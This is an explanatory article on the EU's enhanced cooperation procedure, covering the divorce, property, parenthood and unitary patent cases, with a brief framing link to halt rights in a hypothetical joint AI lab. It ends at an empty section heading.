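# Enhanced Cooperation: How EU States Proceed When a Minority Blocks, and What It Means for a Halt Right in a Joint AI Lab

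## How some EU states can act without the others

The European Union has 27 member states and passes most of its laws by majority vote. In some fields, including taxation, cross-border family law and foreign policy, its treaties require unanimity, so one government's vote against a proposal defeats it. When that happens, a procedure called enhanced cooperation lets at least nine member states adopt common rules through the Union's institutions. The rules bind only the states that take part. The Council of the EU's explainer *Enhanced cooperation* (2026) describes the procedure as a way for a group to move forward when the whole Union "cannot reach agreement within a reasonable period".

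Under enhanced cooperation, a government that votes no can still keep the rules out of its own country, but it may lose the power to block them in other member states. Members of a joint AI lab, in which several states together own and govern the development of the most capable AI systems, would face a similar problem if each could order a halt to training but the others could continue anyway. Nobody has built such a lab, but EU governments have used enhanced cooperation since 2010, and the results can be studied.

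The newest candidate for enhanced cooperation is a proposal on parenthood. In December 2022 the European Commission proposed that parenthood established in one member state should be recognised in all the others. EU law already guarantees this for purposes such as free movement, but not for inheritance or for a parent's authority to decide on a child's schooling or medical treatment. An estimated 2 million children faced that gap at the time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026). The proposal needed unanimity, and on 4 December 2026, after almost four years of talks, the justice ministers formally recorded that they did not have it. According to the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026), this step opens the way for some member states to proceed without the others.

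### The institutions and their votes

The European Commission is the Union's executive, and in most fields only it can propose laws. The Council of the EU, made up of one minister from each national government, votes on its proposals. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, adopts most laws jointly with the Council. Parliament has a smaller role in several of the fields where the Council must act unanimously. On parenthood, for instance, the Council only has to consult Parliament.

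Under unanimity, a single vote against blocks a proposal. The usual rule is the qualified majority, by which the Council passes about 80% of EU legislation, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. It requires 55% of the member states, currently 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. A group of states large enough to prevent this is called a blocking minority. States that rely on the population test to block must number at least four, however many people live in them. Under the qualified majority rule, an abstention counts as a vote against.

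### Authorisation first, rules second

The basic provision is Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU). A second treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), gives the details in its Articles 326 to 334. The process has two parts. The Council permits a group of states to go ahead through an authorising decision, and an implementing act contains the rules.

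States that want to use enhanced cooperation send the Commission a request setting out the scope and objectives of the project. The Commission may then submit a proposal to the Council. If it declines, it must give the states its reasons, and the project can end there without any government having voted on it. A proposal also needs the consent of the Parliament, which can refuse it but cannot rewrite the text.

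The Council then votes on whether the group may proceed. All 27 governments take part, including those that intend to stay out, and a qualified majority is enough even where the law that the group wants to adopt would need unanimity. A single government can therefore block such a law for the whole Union, but it cannot by itself stop others from trying to adopt it among themselves. *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation* (Böttner, 2022), a legal analysis, found that every case up to that year had arisen in a field where the treaties require unanimity. The procedure is also available for laws that need only a qualified majority, but deadlock is rarer there.

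Enhanced cooperation needs at least nine participants, and at least 15 states must vote to authorise it. If only nine states want to take part, at least six others must vote to authorise a project they don't want to join. *Defragmenting the Single Market through 'Enhanced Cooperation'*, from the think tank Friends of Europe, points out that the six largest member states hold about 70% of the population but would still have to persuade three smaller ones to join them. In a few matters of criminal justice, the treaty requires no authorising vote, and states set up the European Public Prosecutor's Office this way.

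Once the group has its authorisation, the Commission makes a second proposal, for the rules themselves. This implementing act follows the procedure the treaties set for its subject, except that only ministers from the participating states vote in the Council. Ministers from all 27 states may attend and speak. If the procedure requires a qualified majority, the act needs the votes of 55% of the participating states (five in a group of nine), representing 65% of the group's population. If it requires unanimity, the act needs the vote of every participant.

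In fields such as tax and family law, each participating state still has a veto after the cooperation is authorised. If nine states take part, any one of them can block the implementing act, while the other 18 can argue against it but cannot block it. A sceptical government therefore has more formal power over the rules if it joins, though it also risks being bound by them. Under Article 333 TFEU, the participants can give up this veto by deciding unanimously to take later decisions by qualified majority. They can also move from a special legislative procedure to the ordinary one, in which the Parliament has an equal say. Neither change is available for decisions with military or defence implications.

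### Who can stop an authorisation

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the official population figures for votes in 2026. The Union has 452.2 million inhabitants, and the states in favour must represent at least 293.9 million of them. For example, suppose a group of states has asked for authorisation, the Commission and the Parliament have agreed, and every government not listed as an objector votes in favour.

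| States voting against | Share of EU population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia | 5.7% | Authorised |
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.8% | Authorised |
| Germany, France, Slovakia, Malta | just under 35% | Authorised |
| Germany, France, Hungary, Slovakia | 37.0% | Blocked |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Blocked |

Without Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, there are still 24 states in favour, with about 94% of the EU's population, far above both thresholds. If the vote had been on the law itself, in a field that requires unanimity, any one of the three could have blocked it.

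Germany, France and Italy, the Union's three most populous countries, cannot together stop the other 24 states from going ahead. Those 24 hold only 53% of the population, short of the required 65%, but the authorisation still passes because the population test does not apply when fewer than four states vote against.

If a fourth state objects, the population test applies again, and the outcome can depend on which state it is. If Malta joins Germany, France and Slovakia in objecting, the states in favour clear the threshold by about 88,000 people. If Hungary joins them instead, the states in favour miss it by nearly 8.9 million.

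The thirteen smallest states can also block a proposal together, even though they have fewer than a tenth of the Union's people. Thirteen votes against leave only 14 in favour, one short of the 15 required. Abstentions have the same effect as votes against, so a proposal could fail because too many governments were indifferent to it. None of these combinations lets one, two or three states block a proposal without allies.

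### Protections for the outsiders

Objectors who lose that vote still have some protection, because authorisation must be a last resort. Article 20 requires the Council to establish that the Union as a whole cannot attain the objectives within a reasonable period, which the article does not define. Böttner argues that this condition requires an actual Commission proposal and serious attempts at compromise in the Council, but not a formal vote. Some other scholars wanted a stricter test that would let a group go ahead only if the states disagreed about whether to act at all, not merely about the content. Böttner finds no support for this in the wording, and in the unitary patent dispute the Court of Justice left the Council wide discretion to judge whether the condition was met. The condition still seems to limit how much a group can take on at once. Governments can show deadlock on a concrete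 proposal much more easily than on a whole policy area, so authorisations tend to cover single projects.

Further limits apply to the content of the rules. Under Article 326 TFEU, enhanced cooperation must comply with existing EU law, so the participants cannot use it to release themselves from rules that already bind everyone. It must not undermine the internal market or the Union's economic, social and territorial cohesion, create barriers to trade between member states, discriminate in that trade or distort competition. Article 20 adds that the cooperation must reinforce European integration. Böttner observes that in practice the institutions mostly compare the proposed rules with having no common rules at all, and few proposals seem likely to fail that test.

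Article 327 requires the participating states to respect the competences, rights and obligations of the states that stay out, which in turn must not impede the cooperation. A government that opposed a proposal is therefore legally bound not to obstruct it once other states have adopted it among themselves.

In return, the rules protect the legal rights of states that stay out, but not their policy preferences. The participants can adopt the same provisions that caused the deadlock, as they did in 2016 with two regulations on the property of international couples, one for marriages and one for registered partnerships. Poland in particular had criticised the link between the two, which brought in same-sex couples, but the participants kept the link.

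Non-participating states are better protected on money. Under Article 332, the participating states bear the costs, apart from the institutions' administrative expenses, unless all 27 members of the Council agree otherwise. Any non-participating state can therefore veto sharing these costs more widely. Countries joining the Union also do not have to accept the rules adopted through enhanced cooperation as a condition of membership.

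### Joining late and leaving

Enhanced cooperation must be open to every member state, both at the start and later, and the Commission and the participating states must encourage others to join. A state that wants to join later notifies the Council and the Commission, and the Commission has four months to confirm its participation. If the Commission thinks the state does not meet the conditions, it indicates what is missing and sets a deadline for re-examining the request. After a second refusal, the state can take its case to the Council, where the participating states decide.

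The conditions for joining have to appear in the authorising decision, on which all 27 governments vote, and this makes it hard for a group to close itself to other states. Böttner adds that the conditions must be objective and of a kind that any member state could meet, so the participants cannot write them to shut out a particular country. The main drawback of joining late is that a state has to accept everything the group has already adopted, including provisions it might have been able to change, or to veto in a field that requires unanimity, had it taken part from the beginning. Some states have still joined late, including some that had strongly resisted the rules at first.

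Article 20 and Articles 326 to 334, which govern enhanced cooperation, contain no right or procedure for a participating state to withdraw, and no provision for the others to suspend it. Article 46 of the Treaty on European Union, which governs a separate defence scheme called permanent structured cooperation, provides for both. A state can leave that scheme by notifying the Council, which takes note that the state has ceased to participate, and the other participants can suspend a member that no longer meets its commitments.

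A state probably cannot withdraw on its own decision once the group has adopted an implementing act. The act binds the state as EU law, so releasing the state would require an amendment, and where decisions need unanimity, every other participant would have to agree. If a state were free to leave because it joined voluntarily, as one could argue, it would be unclear whom it had to notify, when the rules would cease to apply, or what would happen to people who had relied on them. Withdrawal is easier before the group adopts an implementing act, because no common rules bind the state yet.

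### Where the procedure does not help

States can use enhanced cooperation only within the Union's non-exclusive competences. This excludes fields where only the Union may legislate, such as customs, trade policy and the monetary policy of the euro countries. States also cannot use it to create powers that the Union lacks. A group that wants to go beyond the treaties has to conclude an ordinary international agreement outside them, as governments did during the euro crisis with the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund, and the Fiscal Compact, a set of budget rules. Böttner suspects that they did so partly because the enhanced cooperation procedure was too rigid.

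States can use enhanced cooperation in foreign policy, but the Council must authorise it unanimously. This defeats much of the purpose, because a government that vetoed the original proposal can also veto the cooperation. The request goes to the Council instead of the Commission. The Commission and the High Representative, the Union's chief diplomat, only give opinions, and the Parliament receives the request only for information.

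This matters because governments complain about vetoes most loudly in foreign policy. At the start of September 2026, eleven governments were calling for an end to them in that area, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). A week later, Euronews reported another Hungarian veto, in *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). Enhanced cooperation could not have got round that veto, because even 26 states cannot admit a new member to the Union if one refuses.

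### From Amsterdam to Lisbon

The procedure dates from the Treaty of Amsterdam, which governments signed in 1997 and which took effect in 1999. It was first called "closer cooperation" and required a majority of the member states to participate. Any government could block the authorising vote by citing important reasons of national policy. The prospect of enlargement prompted a revision. EUR-Lex's *Closer cooperation*, an official summary from the period, describes institutions that still worked on principles inherited from an organisation of six. The Treaty of Nice, in force from 2003, introduced the present name and set the minimum at eight states, a bare majority of the 15 members at the time. In most fields it also replaced the national veto with a right to have the heads of government discuss the matter first. The minimum stayed at eight as the Union grew, until the Treaty of Lisbon,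 in force since December 2009, raised it to nine, now a third of the membership. Lisbon also opened the procedure to defence, generally required the Parliament's consent outside foreign policy, and allowed a group to switch to majority voting.

No group of states used the procedure in its first decade, but the possibility of using it had some effect on negotiations. In 2001 the Commission proposed a European arrest warrant, which needed unanimity. Italy wanted a shorter list of the offences for which a state would have to hand over a suspect without checking that the act was also a crime under its own law. The Commission and the Parliament both favoured going ahead without Italy if necessary, and Italy gave way. Böttner attributes this to outside pressure and to the damage to the government's reputation at home, so the threat of exclusion was probably only part of the cause. The Commission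 had also proposed a directive on energy taxation in 1997. After four years of deadlock, it publicly raised the idea of enhanced cooperation, and all the governments agreed on a text in 2003.

States that favour a proposal do not always want to use enhanced cooperation to pass it. An anti-discrimination directive proposed in 2008 met a similar deadlock, and in late 2014 the Italian presidency of the Council suggested enhanced cooperation as a way out. The Council rejected the suggestion, partly because governments did not want the protection of basic rights to differ between member states.

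## Rome III: the divorce rules that Sweden would not accept

In 2010 a group of member states used enhanced cooperation for the first time, to adopt common rules on international divorce. Their regulation, known as Rome III, determines only which country's law a court must apply when a couple has ties to more than one country. It leaves the grounds for divorce to national law.

### One couple, several possible laws

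Suppose Ingrid, a Swede, and Paolo, an Italian, marry in 2020 and settle in Munich. The marriage fails, and Ingrid moves back to Stockholm. Paolo stays in Munich and does not want a divorce.

German law normally requires spouses to live apart for a year before divorcing. If one of them objects, the court must also find that the marriage has broken down, unless they have lived apart for three years. Swedish law requires neither a reason nor a separation. Paolo's objection would only make Ingrid wait six months for her divorce.

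A separate EU regulation, which binds every member state except Denmark, often lets spouses choose between courts in different countries. Paolo can apply in Munich, where the couple last lived together and where he still lives. Ingrid, as a Swedish citizen, can apply in Stockholm once she has lived there for six months. Whoever applies first chooses the court, because the second court has to defer to the first. If each court follows its own country's rules about which law to apply, that spouse in effect chooses the law too. This gives both of them a reason to hurry, even if one would rather wait or try to reconcile.

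Around 170,000 international marriages in the EU ended in divorce each year, according to *Sweden blocks EU move over divorce law*, a January 2008 Reuters report in Dawn. The Local, reporting on the same meeting of justice ministers, said couples from different EU countries accounted for about a fifth of all divorces in the bloc.

### What Sweden objected to

In July 2006 the Commission proposed letting spouses agree on which country's law would govern their divorce, with common fallback rules for couples who had not. The European Parliament's *Civil judicial cooperation* (2008) explains that the aim was for courts in every member state to normally apply the same law to a given couple, so that neither spouse would gain by choosing the court. Courts would therefore sometimes have to apply foreign divorce law. For example, a judge in Stockholm might have to require a couple to complete the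 German separation period before divorcing.

Sweden would not accept this. Its justice minister, Beatrice Ask, told reporters at the January 2008 meeting, "In Sweden, we always apply Swedish law on divorce." She regarded the right to divorce as fundamental to equality between the sexes. In a letter to Lovro Šturm, the Slovenian minister in the chair, Ask argued that applying foreign rules, such as long separation periods or a requirement to prove fault, to some groups would be a major setback.

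Šturm countered with the example of a German couple who married in Germany. If the husband then moved to Sweden and filed for divorce there, his wife would have to accept Swedish law, although it had no connection with their marriage. Franco Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, found it "a bit strange" to think that another democratic member state offered less protection.

Frattini's reply addressed only part of the Swedish concern, because the rules could also require a court to apply the law of a country outside the Union. In April 2007 European Sources Online reported that Sweden feared its courts would have to enforce restrictive laws, including ones based on Sharia. Council officials pointed to a public order clause that would let judges refuse to apply such laws. Officials also suggested compromises to limit how often courts would need foreign law, but European Sources Online reported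 that Sweden still saw no need for the EU to act in this field. The Swedish parliament was pressing the government to maintain that position.

Other governments also had doubts, some for the opposite reason. Küchler (2006) reported that Malta, which did not allow divorce, would oppose any proposal obliging its courts to get round the ban by applying foreign law. The Irish justice ministry, quoted in Conflict of Laws' *Green paper on applicable law in divorce matters unpopular in Brussels*, worried that EU nationals living in Ireland could divorce on easier grounds than the Irish constitution permitted. Finland and the Netherlands shared some of Sweden's reluctance to apply foreign law, and the United Kingdom, then a member, worried about the cost of finding experts on it.

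Ireland and the United Kingdom had a treaty right to stay out of EU laws in this field, and those laws did not apply to Denmark, so none of the three needed a veto to protect its own courts. Sweden and Malta had no such exemption. Letting each court apply its own law might have satisfied nearly all the doubters, but it would have defeated the purpose of the proposal. By January 2008, only Sweden still opposed the proposal completely, according to a diplomat quoted in the Reuters report.

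### From ten requests to fourteen participants

At that meeting Frattini ruled out going ahead without Sweden. The ministers tried again in June and met another refusal, which Agence Europe's *Ministers again stall over Rome III* (2008) described as categorical. At its meeting on 5 and 6 June 2008, the Council concluded that unanimity was impossible then and in the near future, although a large majority of governments supported the proposal's aims. Conflict of Laws reported that nine member states informally told the Council on 25 July that they planned to use enhanced cooperation.

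Parltrack's *Enhanced cooperation in the area of the law applicable to divorce*, a record of the legislative file, lists ten states that sent formal requests in 2008 and 2009: Bulgaria, Greece, Spain, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Hungary, Austria, Romania and Slovenia. Greece withdrew on 3 March 2010, which left nine, the minimum required. The Commission made its proposals later that month, and Belgium, Germany, Latvia, Malta and Portugal joined the group.

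The European Parliament gave its consent by 615 votes to 30, according to Parltrack, and the Council adopted the authorising decision on 12 July 2010. The Parliament also asked the participants to switch to the ordinary legislative procedure, but they kept the special one, so the Parliament only gave an opinion and each of the fourteen governments had a veto. The governments adopted the implementing act, Regulation 1259/2010, on 20 December 2010, and their courts began to apply it on 21 June 2012.

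### How a court finds the applicable law

Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010), spouses can agree on any of four laws:

- the law of the country where they live when they make the agreement
- the law of the country where they last lived, if one of them still lives there
- the law of either spouse's nationality
- the law of the court that hears the case

The spouses must put the agreement in writing, date it and sign it. They can normally do so only before one of them applies to a court, although some countries also allow it during the case.

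If the spouses have made no agreement, the court works down a list and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. the law of the country where the spouses live when the case begins
2. the law of the country where they last lived, if they stopped living there no more than a year before the case began and one of them still lives there
3. the law of the country of which both are nationals
4. the law of the court's own country

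The law that applies under Rome III can be that of any country, including a member state outside the group. It governs only the divorce or legal separation. Other rules determine what happens to the couple's property and children, and whether one spouse must support the other.

Three clauses let courts avoid results that their own legal system rejects. Under Article 10, a court applies its own law if the foreign law has no divorce or gives one spouse less access to it because of their sex. Article 12 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign provision that is "manifestly incompatible" with its country's public policy. Under Article 13, no court has to grant a divorce if its own country's law has no divorce or does not regard the marriage as valid.

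The first half of Article 13 let Malta, the only participant without divorce, join without giving up the ban it had defended since 2006. Malta legalised divorce in 2011, before the regulation began to apply. The article's second half has been of more lasting use because it covers same-sex couples in countries that do not recognise their marriages.

Sweden's position was harder to accommodate. Article 10 addresses its fear of laws that discriminate against women, but a long separation period applies equally to husbands and wives, and a court could hardly call it manifestly incompatible with public policy when several other member states have one. The Court of Justice confirmed how narrow Article 10 is in JE v KF (2020), where a Romanian court had to apply Italian law, which required a legal separation before divorce. The Court held that Article 10's exception for laws that do not provide for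 divorce covers only laws that allow no divorce in any form, so the Romanian court could not use its own law to avoid the Italian condition. Swedish courts would have been in the same position if Sweden had joined, which is what Ask had objected to.

### The couple in Munich and in Stockholm

Eight months after leaving Munich, Ingrid has lived in Sweden long enough to apply for divorce there, and Paolo can still apply in Germany. The table shows which law each court would use, assuming Swedish courts follow the practice Ask described in 2008.

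| Agreement between the spouses | Court in Munich | Court in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| None | German law | Swedish law |
| Written choice of Italian law | Italian law | Swedish law |
| Written choice of Swedish law | Swedish law | Swedish law |

The spouses made no agreement, and the Munich court cannot use the first rule because they no longer live in the same country. The second rule applies because they last lived together in Germany, less than a year ago, and Paolo still lives there. If they had signed a choice of Swedish law while they were still on good terms, the German judge would have to apply it even though Sweden does not take part. A Swedish judge has no similar duty to honour a choice of Italian law.

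By staying out, Sweden preserved the use of Swedish law in Swedish courts, which Ask had defended. Under the separate regulation on jurisdiction, Germany and Italy must recognise a Swedish divorce even if their own law would not have allowed it on the same facts. But Sweden could not extend its law to Swedes who divorce elsewhere. If Paolo applies first, Ingrid's case goes ahead in Munich under German law.

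The race to court that the Commission wanted to end therefore continues for couples like this one. The rules have not fully ended it among the participating states either. If Ingrid were Spanish and she and Paolo had both returned to their home countries, none of the first three rules would apply, and each court would use its own law.

Lithuania joined the cooperation in 2012, Greece in 2014 and Estonia in 2016, which brought the number of participating states to 17. Greece returned four years after withdrawing, on terms that other states had set.

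### Couples' property: Sweden joins and Hungary stays out

The next family-law dispute was over who owns what when an international couple separates or one of them dies. In March 2011 the Commission proposed two regulations, one for married couples and one for registered partners. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation* (2016), negotiators had settled most technical questions by December 2014. The remaining difficulty was that some member states lacked same-sex marriage, registered partnerships, or both.

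The compromise texts did not require any country to introduce them. Some of the hesitant governments thought this was enough, but others feared that recognising the property consequences of such relationships would indirectly affect their own family law. Most governments insisted on adopting the two regulations together so that couples would be treated equally. The Council gave the hesitant governments a year to reflect, and on 3 December 2015 it concluded that the Union as a whole could not agree within a reasonable period.

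By February 2016 seventeen states, with 67% of the Union's population, had asked to go ahead. They included Sweden but not Hungary, Romania or Latvia, which had all been founding participants in Rome III. Cyprus joined later in the process, making 18. The Council authorised the cooperation on 9 June 2016, and the participants adopted both regulations on 24 June. They could move so quickly because they had asked for rules based on the compromise texts that ministers had already discussed in December.

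Sweden's participation in the property rules, which also oblige courts to apply foreign law, suggests that its objection in 2008 was to foreign divorce law in particular. Unless the spouses have chosen otherwise, the main rule is that the law of the country where they first lived together after the wedding applies, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced cooperation in the area of jurisdiction, applicable law and the recognition* (2016). For Ingrid and Paolo that is Germany. If they agree to let the Stockholm court divide their property as well, it will apply Swedish law to the divorce and German law to the property.

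### Parenthood: the first formal step

The parenthood proposal of December 2022 is now at the stage that the divorce rules reached in June 2008 and the property rules reached in December 2015.

| Step | Divorce | Couples' property | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes rules for the whole Union | July 2006 | March 2011 | December 2022 |
| Council records that unanimity is out of reach | June 2008 | December 2015 | December 2026 |
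| Council authorises a group to go ahead | July 2010 | June 2016 | still to come |
| Participants adopt the rules | December 2010 | June 2016 | still to come |
| Rules apply in full | June 2012 | January 2019 | still to come |

On 4 December 2026 the justice ministers recorded that they were not unanimous. This supports a later finding that enhanced cooperation is a last resort, but it does not authorise the cooperation or commit any government to taking part. The next steps are a formal request from at least nine states, then the authorising decision, and then the implementing act, which the participants must adopt unanimously.

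The first family-law project took about four years from the Council's finding to full application, and the second took about three. At a similar pace, the parenthood rules would start to apply in 2030.

Finding nine states should be easy. A senior diplomat told NewsIreland.EU's *Ireland leads majority on parenthood rights* (2026) that well over nine favoured going ahead, and Luxembourg's justice minister, Elisabeth Margue, hoped for as many participants as possible, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Supports Cross-Border Parenthood Recognition, Children's Rights at EU Justice Council* (2026). It is less clear whether Ireland will take part. It chaired the final negotiations, and NewsIreland.EU counts it among the states that will press ahead. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on jurisdiction, applicable law, recognition of decisions* (2026), a note written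 in May for the ministers' next debate, says Ireland had not used its right to opt in, though it could still join after adoption. Denmark is outside the proposal under its own treaty protocol.

NewsIreland.EU reports that Hungary, Romania and Poland were among the states that blocked the proposal, and that they did so over the rights of same-sex parents. Without allies, these three cannot stop an authorisation. Their opposition may also be less fixed than this account implies. *EU continues to be divided on recognition of European parenthood*, a Brussels Times report on the ministers' June 2026 debate, found that Hungary and Poland had come to support the proposal's purpose but still had reservations about national law.

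Surrogacy is a harder problem, because it divides the states that are likely to take part. The proposal covers all children, however they were conceived or born. In 2024 the Belgian government, then chairing the Council, suggested three ways to accommodate countries that prohibit surrogacy. Courts could invoke public policy, certain national rules would override the regulation, and countries could use a separate national procedure to recognise parenthood after surrogacy. Most delegations saw this as a possible basis for compromise, but four still had objections, two of them on matters other than surrogacy. By May 2026, after more than thirty technical meetings, the glass was "not even half full", according to a Council note. Negotiators had not even agreed on when to assess where a child lives, which would usually determine the applicable law.

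Agence Europe reported that at the June debate, Finland, Austria, Spain, France, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia asked for safeguards for their national choices on surrogacy. Spain's minister called surrogacy a form of violence against women, while Belgium's minister wanted the regulation to include children born through it. Ireland has since negotiated a compromise text that its justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, presents as the basis for enhanced cooperation. But going ahead without Hungary, Poland and Romania does not settle the disagreement between Spain and Belgium, and if both join, each will have a veto over the final regulation. The states that want the widest protection for children may have to accept broad exceptions for surrogacy or proceed without some of the Union's largest countries.

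## The unitary patent: going ahead without Spain and Italy

In the second use of enhanced cooperation, in 2011, 25 of the EU's 27 member states set out to create a patent that takes effect in many countries at once. Spain and Italy refused to take part because of the patent's language rules. Sweden had not gone to court over the divorce rules, but Spain and Italy asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the authorisation. The judges then had to decide how much protection a government has when others proceed despite its veto.

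### One patent instead of a bundle

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. Since the late 1970s, inventors have been able to seek protection in many countries with a single application to the European Patent Office (EPO). The EPO belongs to a non-EU organisation whose 40 member states include every EU country and others such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom (EPO, 2026).

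The EPO examines the application centrally, but the European patent it grants is a bundle of national patents. The owner may have to file translations or complete other formalities in each country, and pays renewal fees to each national office. Owners have also traditionally had to sue in each country's courts, which can reach different results. A unitary patent is a European patent that has the same effect in all the countries it covers. The owner asks the EPO for unitary status after the patent is granted, at no charge, and then pays one renewal fee.

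A pump maker in Valencia that wants protection in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands would pay four renewal fees a year with a bundle of national patents, but only one with a unitary patent. If a rival copies the pump, a single court can order the rival to stop in all 18 countries the system now covers. The disadvantage is that the rival can also attack the whole patent in a single case.

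The EPO's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025) estimates that a unitary patent costs €7,388 up to its tenth year, compared with €10,767 for a bundle in four countries. The official fees are almost the same, so nearly all the saving comes from other expenses. A firm that needs protection in only one or two countries may still find the bundle cheaper.

### Why language was the obstacle

Article 118 TFEU lets the Council and the Parliament create a European patent under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council decides by qualified majority. But the Council must adopt the language rules unanimously. A patent needs language rules, so a government that disliked them could hold up the patent.

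The EPO works in English, French and German, and the Commission's plan kept to those three. Inventors could apply in any EU language and receive compensation for the cost of translation, but the EPO would grant the patent in one of its own languages. Owners would also supply some translations, for information only, until machine translation was good enough. In a dispute, the patent owner would have to provide a translation.

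Spain and Italy argued that the plan would favour businesses that work in English, French or German, and that researchers elsewhere would find it harder to learn what a patent covered. A pump maker in Valencia might have to check a patent in German before launching a new product, while a competitor in Stuttgart could read it without help. But much of the plan's appeal was that it avoided translation costs, and adding Spanish and Italian would have reduced the savings. Most of the governments that accepted the plan also had national languages that it left out.

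### From the proposal to the authorisation

The Commission first proposed an EU-wide patent on 5 July 2000. Governments reached a common approach in 2003 but had still not agreed on a law when the Commission proposed separate language rules on 30 June 2010. According to the Council's authorising decision, which WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property) publishes in full, the Council recorded on 10 November 2010 that it had no unanimity on the language rules. On 10 December it confirmed that the difficulties were insurmountable and that unanimity was impossible for the foreseeable future.

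Twelve states requested enhanced cooperation in letters dated 7, 8 and 13 December, so some of them had written before the second meeting. The Commission proposed authorising it on 14 December, and thirteen more states asked to join. The Council authorised all 25 to go ahead on 10 March 2011, just over eight months after the Commission had proposed the language rules. Spain and Italy were too few to block this.

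### Did the others evade the veto?

Spain and Italy brought their actions at the end of May 2011, as Cases C-274/11 and C-295/11. The Court of Justice of the European Union grouped their arguments into five pleas and rejected all of them in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013).

In one plea, Spain and Italy argued that the Council had no power to authorise the cooperation because only the Union may legislate on patents. They said a patent is a monopoly, so it falls under the competition rules for the internal market. The Court accepted that intellectual property matters for competition, but held that "competition rules" in the treaties means a specific set of provisions that does not include Article 118. A European patent belongs to the internal market, where the Union and its members share the power to legislate.

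Spain and Italy's central plea was misuse of powers. They said the real purpose of the authorisation was to shut them out of the language negotiations and deprive them of their veto. In their view, enhanced cooperation was meant for cases where some states were not yet ready to act with the rest, not for bypassing states that were taking part but disagreed about the terms.

To prove misuse of powers, a government needs objective evidence that an institution used a power solely or chiefly for a purpose other than the one it was given for, or to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe. The Court found neither. The treaties do not exclude enhanced cooperation from fields that require unanimity, and Article 333 presupposes its use there, because it allows participants to switch from unanimity to majority voting.

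The Court also rejected the distinction between states that are not ready and states that disagree. The condition that the Union cannot reach an objective within a reasonable period can be met either because some governments have no interest in common rules or because all of them want rules but cannot agree on the content.

Spain also argued under this plea that the participants should have acted outside EU law. The European Patent Convention, the 1973 treaty behind the EPO, lets a group of its members agree on a unitary patent among themselves, and Spain said the participants were really making such an agreement. The Court replied that they could have chosen that route but did not have to.

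Hungary and Poland both intervened on the Council's side. The treaty interpretation they supported would now let other states adopt parenthood rules despite Hungary's and Poland's objections.

### How hard governments must try first

Spain and Italy also argued that the Council had not treated enhanced cooperation as a last resort. Spain said less than six months had passed between the language proposal and the Commission's proposal to authorise enhanced cooperation. It wanted the Court to ignore the previous decade, because ministers had not discussed the languages in substance after 2003. Italy conceded that the Council had broad discretion and that the Court could review the Council's finding only to a limited extent, but argued that the language talks had been so brief that the Council had clearly broken the last-resort condition.

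The Council may authorise a group of states to go ahead only if a compromise that the whole Union could adopt is impossible in the foreseeable future. The Court called this condition "particularly important". It warned that allowing enhanced cooperation after every failed negotiation would harm the search for such a compromise.

But the Court left most of that judgement to the Council, because the Council is best placed to know whether governments are willing to compromise and can offer proposals that might succeed. The judges check only whether the Council examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially and gave adequate reasons.

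The Court found that the Council had met this test. Like the Council, it took into account negotiations going back to 2000, and it noted that governments had discussed many language arrangements but none had won enough support. Spain and Italy had offered no specific evidence to the contrary. Italy also complained that the Council's reasons were too short, but the Court accepted a summary because both governments had taken part in the talks and knew the background.

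An objector would therefore probably need to identify a concrete compromise that other governments were prepared to support, or facts that the Council had ignored. It would not be enough to say that another year of talks might have helped. Hungary, Poland and Romania would find it difficult to show either on parenthood, after almost four years of talks.

### Effects on the states outside

In another plea, Spain and Italy argued that the cooperation would harm the internal market and the non-participating states. They predicted that innovative business would move to the participating states. They also said that a patent for only part of the Union would damage the degree of uniformity that European patents already provided. Italy pointed out that Article 118 refers to protection "throughout the Union".

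The Court answered that limited reach is inherent in enhanced cooperation and cannot in itself breach the treaties. It also rejected the claim that a unitary patent would bring no benefit. National law determines how far each patent in a bundle protects its owner, whereas a unitary patent would give the same protection in 25 countries.

Spain also argued that its right to join later was worthless if it had to accept language rules it had already refused. The Court held that participating states may adopt rules to which a non-participating state would never have agreed. Spain kept its own patent law and could still join on the same terms as any other state.

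The judges declined to consider whether the language rules themselves would distort competition, because those rules were still only a plan when the Council authorised the cooperation. They gave a similar answer to Spain's remaining plea, that the Council had approved a new kind of patent without specifying which courts would hear disputes about it. An authorising decision has to state the cooperation's scope and objectives, and the participants can work out the rest later.

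### Is the review too weak?

*Enhanced cooperation as a tool to…enhance integration? (2014)*, a law journal commentary on the judgment, found that the case raised doubts about allowing different rules for different states in the internal market, where integration has gone furthest. It advised governments that object to a particular feature to challenge the final rules instead of the authorisation. Its author hoped the Court would then enforce the treaty conditions properly.

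Light review of the last-resort condition is a problem because the governments that want to go ahead help decide whether agreement with the others is still possible, and they have an interest in finding that it is not. If the judges check only how carefully the Council examined the question and what reasons it gave, they could uphold a well-documented decision even if the majority had stopped looking for a compromise.

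Part of the Court's answer to this is that the Commission and the Parliament must also agree to an authorisation, and that the Council's members have seen the negotiations at first hand. A stricter review, which even Italy did not ask for, would also require judges to predict what 27 governments might accept, and an objector could always claim that one more round of talks would have succeeded.

This reply is convincing for the patent, which governments had discussed for ten years. It is less convincing for a new proposal that meets early resistance, because the Court set no minimum period for talks and did not say how much of that time governments must spend on the point of disagreement. In the patent case, governments had had a separate proposal on that point for less than six months.

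### Spain's second challenge

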